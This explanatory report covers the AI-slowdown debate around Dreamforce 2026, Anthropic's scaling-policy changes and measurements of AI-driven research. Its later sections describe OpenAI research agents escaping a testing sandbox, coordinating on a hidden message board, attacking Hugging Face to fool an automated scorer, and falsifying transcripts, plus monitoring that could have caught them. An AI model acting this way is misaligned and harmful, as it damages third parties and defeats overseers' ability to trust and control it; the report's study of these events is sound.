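# Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce 2026: whether AI development should slow down

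## The conference, the speakers and what a slowdown means

On 15 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang gave opposite advice on the pace of AI development at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, in San Francisco. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, renewed a call for slower development and asked companies to review their own safety practices. Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the industry to "run as fast as you can" and said it needed no new laws. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed them separately. Amodei spoke first and Huang later in the same keynote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. They did not debate face to face, though some of the coverage gives that impression. 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a long Chinese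 account of the day, uses the word "debate" in its headline but notes further down that the speakers never appeared in the same shot.

### Dreamforce and the companies on its stage

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep track of their contacts, sales in progress and customer complaints. At Dreamforce, it shows new products to the people who buy and run that software. The 2026 conference lasted from 15 to 17 September, with the main keynote on the first morning, according to クラウド Watch's *Anthropic、NVIDIA、Siemensなどのパートナー各社のCEOが集結したDreamforce基調講演* (2026). Salesforce also offered an optional training camp beforehand for people working towards its professional certificates.

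ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) reports that more than 43,000 people came to the conference and about 12,000 of them heard Huang's part of the keynote. Benioff told the audience that 10,000 people were in the room and gave his own figure of 10 million watching online.

Few of these people train AI models. They buy AI or decide whether their employer should, and according to 虎嗅网, Benioff asked Amodei what the managers in the hall and on the stream should be doing now. Albertson (2026) explained in *AI progress and responsibility* that both guests had also come to help launch products. Amodei was there for Claudeforce, a partnership that Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2026 Media Resources* (2026) dates to 26 August and that lets customers use Claude on their Salesforce data. Huang was there for Koa, a model specialised in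 CRM data, which Salesforce built on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Kelly (2026) reported in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* that the pace of AI development nevertheless took over the conversation with Amodei, who had published an essay on the subject three days earlier.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, also talked with Benioff at the conference the same day. 虎嗅网 reports that he spoke between Amodei and Huang, but Salesforce's listing for the main keynote includes leaders from Nvidia, Anthropic and Siemens and not Altman, so he may have spoken in a separate session.

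Anthropic and OpenAI both train large AI models and sell access to them, Anthropic under the name Claude and OpenAI through its GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Nvidia mainly designs the processors that much of the industry uses to train and run its models. It also publishes Nemotron as an "open-weight" model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A slowdown would therefore limit Anthropic's and OpenAI's own work, and would affect Nvidia mostly through its customers' orders.

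### Frontier models, agents and alignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay he published before Dreamforce, that the models of 2023 could not act in the world "in any coherent way". The frontier models of 2026 can, and companies increasingly run them as agents. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human help. To fix a bug in a program, for example, an agent may read the code, write a correction, run the tests and try another fix if they fail.

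Much of the dispute rests on a distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Its capabilities are the things it can do, such as write software or find a security hole. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and also refers to research on how to do so. A model can be capable without being aligned. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei grants that the damage was minimal, but he worries about a later group of agents, no better aligned but far more capable. On this view, risk grows whenever capabilities improve faster than alignment, so a person can favour AI, as Amodei says he does, and still object to the speed of its development.

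The speed of AI development can itself change through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A model writes code and runs experiments for the next model. If the next model is better at that work, the one after it may arrive sooner. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that four years earlier models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI developers. Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, and people still direct and check a good deal of the work. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called for legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, thereby acknowledging that a partial form is already under way.

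### From training to release

A new model goes through several stages before customers can use it. The stages overlap in practice because companies test models during training and keep training them after testing.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds an enormous collection of text and other data through a neural network, which predicts each next piece. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve the predictions. The resulting network has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and skill but is not yet much use as an assistant.

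In post-training, the developer trains that raw model to answer questions and complete tasks. This training uses examples of good answers as well as reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's attempts and the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Developers do much of their alignment work at this stage, and much can go wrong, because a model may learn to get high scores from the grader instead of doing the task.

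Testing, which the industry usually calls evaluation, covers both capabilities and alignment. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers have to let it try, so they build a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should have no way out to the real internet.

A company often starts using a model internally well before the public hears of it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and check other models. Recursive self-improvement takes place at this stage and doesn't require the model to be released. A company can also keep a model internal permanently.

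Release means offering the model to outsiders. A company can later restrict or withdraw a model if it sells access through its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights, because other people then have copies.

A safety rule that applies at the moment of sale is enough, or nearly enough, for most products, but it suits AI models less well. A car with bad brakes harms very few people while it stays in the factory. Kelly, however, describes a series of incidents in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their testing environments, with breaches at outside companies including Hugging Face. Those breaches began in testing, so a rule that applied only to release would have come too late. Such a rule also wouldn't cover internal use, even if a company's models were rapidly helping to build better ones. Amodei's proposals would apply before release. He wants outside safety experts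 to work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and to examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Huang's advice at Dreamforce concerned products, and a company following it would make its decision at release.

### Four meanings of "slowing down"

News reports of the event disagreed about whether anyone had called for a slowdown. Abril (2026), in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*, presented the two speeches as directly opposed. LeMagIT, a French trade publication, reported in *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) that the industry's leaders had unanimously rejected slowing down, but added that Amodei had not entirely ruled it out. The claim of unanimity is hard to reconcile with an essay in which Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", unless slowing down means halting, which he does reject.

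Amodei's own phrasing has sometimes been unclear. Days before the conference, he used "slow down" without qualification, as in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*. People use the term for at least four different proposals: stopping for good, pausing, slowing the growth of capabilities, and delaying the release of a product.

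Stopping for good would end the development of more capable AI, with no date for starting again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, came close to this in Time magazine in March 2023, when he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Neither Amodei nor Huang wants this. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He believes that AI can be built safely, but writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Huang attached no such condition to the progress of the industry as a whole.

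A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable models, and its supporters differ mainly over what should happen while it lasts. Lifland (2026) proposes a pause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement to slow down. If the talks failed and China's leadership seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects both a general pause and stopping, and Huang's advice to the industry is incompatible with a pause.

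Amodei supports slowing the growth of capabilities, which he calls pacing. Under this approach, companies continue training but take enough time between one level of capability and the next to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. "Progress will still seem fast," Amodei writes. The clearest example came in November, when he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work.

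The same example shows that pacing and pausing can be hard to tell apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called the decision a delay. On the discussion forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause. Amodei classed it as pacing. "Pause" seems a fair description for one company and one stage of work, but the decision did not bind Anthropic's competitors or commit Anthropic to holding its other models where they were. Lifland's pause, by contrast, would cover AI research and development generally.

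Huang opposes pacing as a rule for the industry. His view of a single company slowing its own training is less clear. As 虎嗅网 paraphrases him, a company whose technology goes wrong should halt and bear the consequences itself, and should not ask everyone else to slow down. By that reasoning, Anthropic would be free to wait six weeks, but neither it nor a government could require OpenAI to do the same.

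Delaying the release of one product is the mildest of the four, and both men accept it. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months over concerns about misuse, but the decision did not limit what the company trained next. Huang said at Dreamforce that a company that is not confident in a product's "functionality, capability or safety" should not release it, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Amodei likewise says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on its developer's willingness to hold it back "when something looks wrong".

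Huang borrowed Amodei's word "pace" but applied it to product launches. According to 虎嗅网, he said a company should delay launching a product that isn't ready ("pace yourself"), while the industry runs as fast as it can. Amodei wants companies to pace gains in capability, most of which they make before there is anything to launch.

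## How AI companies came to ask for slower progress, 2023 to July 2026

The first call for a slowdown to attract wide attention came from outside the leading AI companies. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

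During those six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. The signers wanted any system that followed the protocols to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other work on AI would continue. They also quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and might need to agree on limits to the growth of computing power. The signers wrote that this point had already come.

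The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder, the early signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. An online guide, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, describes Musk as the only leader of an AI company who signed, but Mostaque led one too. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

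No pause followed. At the end of the six months, the institute published a collection of comments from signers, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). By then the US Congress had held hearings and the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, though it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to either. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" they might slow down. "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," he said. Employees of those companies made much the same complaint three years later.

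### Amodei's case against a pause

In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), a podcast interview of 6 August 2025, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei whether the big risk was that regulation would slow AI down. People might then miss its benefits, which Collison suggested could include economic growth of 10 percent a year. Amodei said he understood the harm of delay, because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. He also thought some of AI's dangers could threaten civilisation, but he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing the technology.

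He gave two reasons, both about feasibility. Geopolitical adversaries would keep building AI whatever American companies did, and investors would resist. He said that even slight proposals had left him with "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". He wrote about money again in a January 2026 essay where, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI "such a glittering prize" that people would find it very difficult to restrain at all.

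In 2025 Amodei wanted safety measures that would slow the technology slightly or not at all. He suggested that growth of 9 percent instead of 10 could "buy insurance against all of these risks". The figures were only an illustration, but they show that he saw any loss of speed as a side effect of safety work. In September 2026 he asked directly for slower development and explained why he had changed his mind.

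A LessWrong user who reposted the exchange objected that Anthropic had once been more open to stopping. In its March 2023 post *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company acknowledged that it might need to support a halt to AI progress if safety proved very hard to achieve. The user doubted that Anthropic had since gathered enough evidence to rule out that possibility.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

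At the time of the interview, Anthropic still had a conditional promise to pause. It had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the open letter's six months ran out. Under the policy, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaces its safety procedures.

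The promise was weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the policy's second version, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protections.

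On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but stronger security for model weights, designed to stop theft by governments, became a recommendation to the industry.

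Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine, "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training."

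In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added that the most demanding safeguards seemed to be beyond any single company, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules.

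Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of public document. One is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says it will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". The other is a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover released models and any internal ones that the company thinks pose significant additional risk, and Anthropic must also use them to explain why it went ahead.

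A narrower promise to delay remains in an appendix, covering only "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay, as long as it keeps a significant lead, until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic does not promise to delay if rivals are close behind and careless, the situation it considered likely enough to rewrite the policy for.

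Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would probably break. They still have substantial reservations. They thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, and doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They also argued that if Anthropic blamed a lack of regulation, it should campaign harder for regulation.

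### Anthropic's post and Amodei's essay, June 2026

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark set out evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, though people still chose which problems to work on. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

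Favaro and Clark considered three futures. Progress might stall, AI might do most of the research while people set its direction, or AI systems might build their successors by themselves. They thought the evidence pointed to the second. They worried that in the third, small faults in alignment could grow from one generation of models to the next until people lost control.

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but they did not ask anyone to begin a pause. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) went further than their post, reporting that the company was urging an industry-wide pause.

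Favaro and Clark acknowledged that this possibility was far away. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggered the pause, what ended it and who settled disputes. Countries have built inspection systems for weapons treaties, but those took decades, and a company can hide a training run much more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. They acknowledged that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

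They wrote that if the means of checking existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is more a continuation of the February appendix than a reversal, because both documents make Anthropic's restraint depend on what its competitors do. The promise to help build the system that would let companies slow down together was new.

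Later in June, Amodei called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws with its backing. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created much paperwork while missing the real risks. He thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws showed that frontier models could threaten banks and essential infrastructure.

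His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The testers would look at four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
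- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only because of these four risks. Amodei wanted protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

This is much stricter than transparency, but a company that passed the tests could still train its next model as fast as it liked. Amodei wrote of blocking "release" and "deployment", not training. He expected that governments might later need harsher measures, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but for the time being, he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

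### The employees' statement of 28 July

The request then spread beyond Anthropic. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several competing companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

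The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces the short letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI development. They did not specify the tools or say when anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signers were not asking any company to slow down at that point.

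Reports give different totals because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The next day thezvi reported 1,224 signers, and Willison's figure was 1,324 by 2 August. thezvi also quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees and 3 percent of OpenAI's had signed. The signers included recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, so the total is a poor measure of expert opinion.

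The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Amodei, Kaplan, Clark and other Anthropic co-founders also signed. Amodei was the only chief executive among the names at the top of the list. The best-known signers in 2023 had mostly been critics and academics asking the labs to stop, whereas this time people who ran research at those labs were asking for outside help to make slowing down possible.

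Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said cautiously that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which was close to the phrase the 2023 signers had quoted back at the company. Altman sounded more definite the day after publication, when he told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

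Signers hoped for different outcomes. In comments that thezvi collected, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee supported pacing but opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused the signers of playing down the danger. He saw little use in "security measures" against machines that could improve themselves beyond human intelligence. thezvi accepted that the text was ambiguous but argued that it had to be to get so many senior signatures. That is probably right, but it also means the signatures show agreement on preparing for a slowdown and very little about whether or when signers wanted one.

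No company promised in the statement or the endorsements to slow down alone. However, OpenAI had just paused its own model training, and Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to.

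## The summer of 2026: faster AI research and the Hugging Face incident

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons why he changed his mind and now wants slower progress. One is the Hugging Face breach, which led OpenAI to pause training in July. The other is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building new ones. Most of the public evidence for that acceleration comes from Anthropic, which knows its own work best but is not neutral.

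### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June that it could trace to Claude more than 80 percent of the lines of code its staff merged into the company's production codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic considers the count conservative because its tracing system misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include some that ordinary software generates automatically. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

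Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Some of the rise since May may come from a different way of counting.

On 17 September, two days after Dreamforce, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude was leading. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI "leads" when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

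By this estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from 1 percent in March. It collaborated with people on more than 90 percent, which must include much of the work it led, and did none of the work fully autonomously, according to Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Modest errors in the ratings would not erase such a steep rise. But Anthropic used its own models to judge how much they contribute, and another rater might distinguish helping from leading differently.

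Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. It screened each action before an agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month, so it blocked over 21,000 actions. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, though Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

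Claude is better at some parts of research than others. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 reached a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so they don't show that a real training run would speed up as much.

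Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path and asked models to suggest a next step from the same point. In 64 percent of cases, a separate Claude model that could see how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. But when Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

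### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

AI can write a larger share of a team's code without saving anyone work. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day, and AI then adds 400 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 80 percent of the code, but the people write as much as before. The extra code may be useful or worth little. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, made this argument in an earlier post and guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code.

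Saving time on one part of a project also has a limited effect on the whole. A 100-day research project might consist of 40 days of programming and 60 days of choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and checking the results. If AI made the programming ten times as fast, it would take 4 days and the whole project would take 64, so research would be about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the other 60 days would limit the speed-up to about 1.7 times.

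Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under the same formula, research would be about 1.35 times as fast if the estimated 26 percent of Anthropic's work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time and people still have to check it.

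Reviewing code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Estimates of the overall speed-up are therefore much lower than the code figures might suggest. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research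 was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Estimates also differ on how much a gain in employees' productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would double only if its employees' productivity gain were roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a very different guess, that progress would double once people worked about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, a genuine fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to doubling its pace, whereas by Anthropic's own calculation the company was still a long way off.

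"Drastically faster" was thus a strong description of what Anthropic had published by mid-September. There is much less doubt that the work was speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that an outside assessment in November put Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks at roughly twice what it had been, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. A modest speed-up matters more if it leads sooner to a model that can take over some of the remaining work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, contrasts people who expect this process to end in full automation with others who see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A rise from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months is hard to reconcile with the "mundane" view, but it doesn't establish that full automation is close.

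### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI meant many of the agents in these runs to work alone and without internet access, but an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Engineers repaired the affected system, which erased the agents' messages, and testing resumed.

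By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. On 9 July an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents turned to Hugging Face on 10 July, broke into its servers the next day and then extended their access. From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

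Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. Staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging system. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents did much less harm than their access would have allowed. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the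 company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and noted that it sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

### What OpenAI and the outside investigators found

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August and called the incident a "warning shot". It traced the agents' behaviour to four problems: they cheated to get higher scores, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced them.

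The test also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had no safe way to give up, and the ones that drove the incident were running with unusually high reasoning effort.

The same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700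 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not looking for the test answers, as many people had assumed. The agents could already produce the required strings of characters, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the information they attacked another company to get could not have raised their scores.

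Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went along with it because it might help the group. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. Amodei based his description of a "fanatically devoted collective" on this behavior, although the agents were less united than that phrase suggests. OpenAI found that some refused to take part, some objected to particular tactics and others disrupted one another's work.

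Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. The agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people, but developers use the same transcripts to find out what an agent has done.

The three researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI did not pay them for the work. It could redact non-public information, but the researchers wrote that they had disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They did not help check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI's account of its failures still depends largely on its own evidence. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate that evidence.

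According to that account, protections OpenAI already had would have made a large difference. The test ran without the safeguards that customers' versions of the models have. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the standard ChatGPT setup and found that this setup could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

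These findings make the incident look more preventable, though not necessarily less worrying, because OpenAI had some of the warning signs in May and failed to act on them. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company said it would pace capabilities "when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead.

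### Similar incidents elsewhere

Amodei writes that "similar, though less severe" incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In July, The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped from closed test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions across all the major AI companies. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and promised to publish more regularly. In October, agents in an outside company's alignment test tried to exploit Epoch AI's website.

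The number of cases makes it difficult to blame one careless company, but it is a poor measure of how often such incidents occur, because companies run enormous numbers of agents, deliberately give some of them hacking tasks, and differ in how hard they look for misbehaviour. Amodei thought the more capable group he feared could exist within 6 to 12 months.

The harm came during internal testing at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirmed that the model that drove most of the attack was an internal prototype the company never meant to release, so Huang's rule about releases would not have applied to it.

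## Amodei's essay of 12 September: the argument and the three-step plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website on Saturday 12 September. AI risk was already in the news that week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with everyone's lives in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His post had more than 160 million views within days, according to *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). Anthropic replied that it wanted the industry to coordinate the release of powerful models in a lawful and verifiable way.

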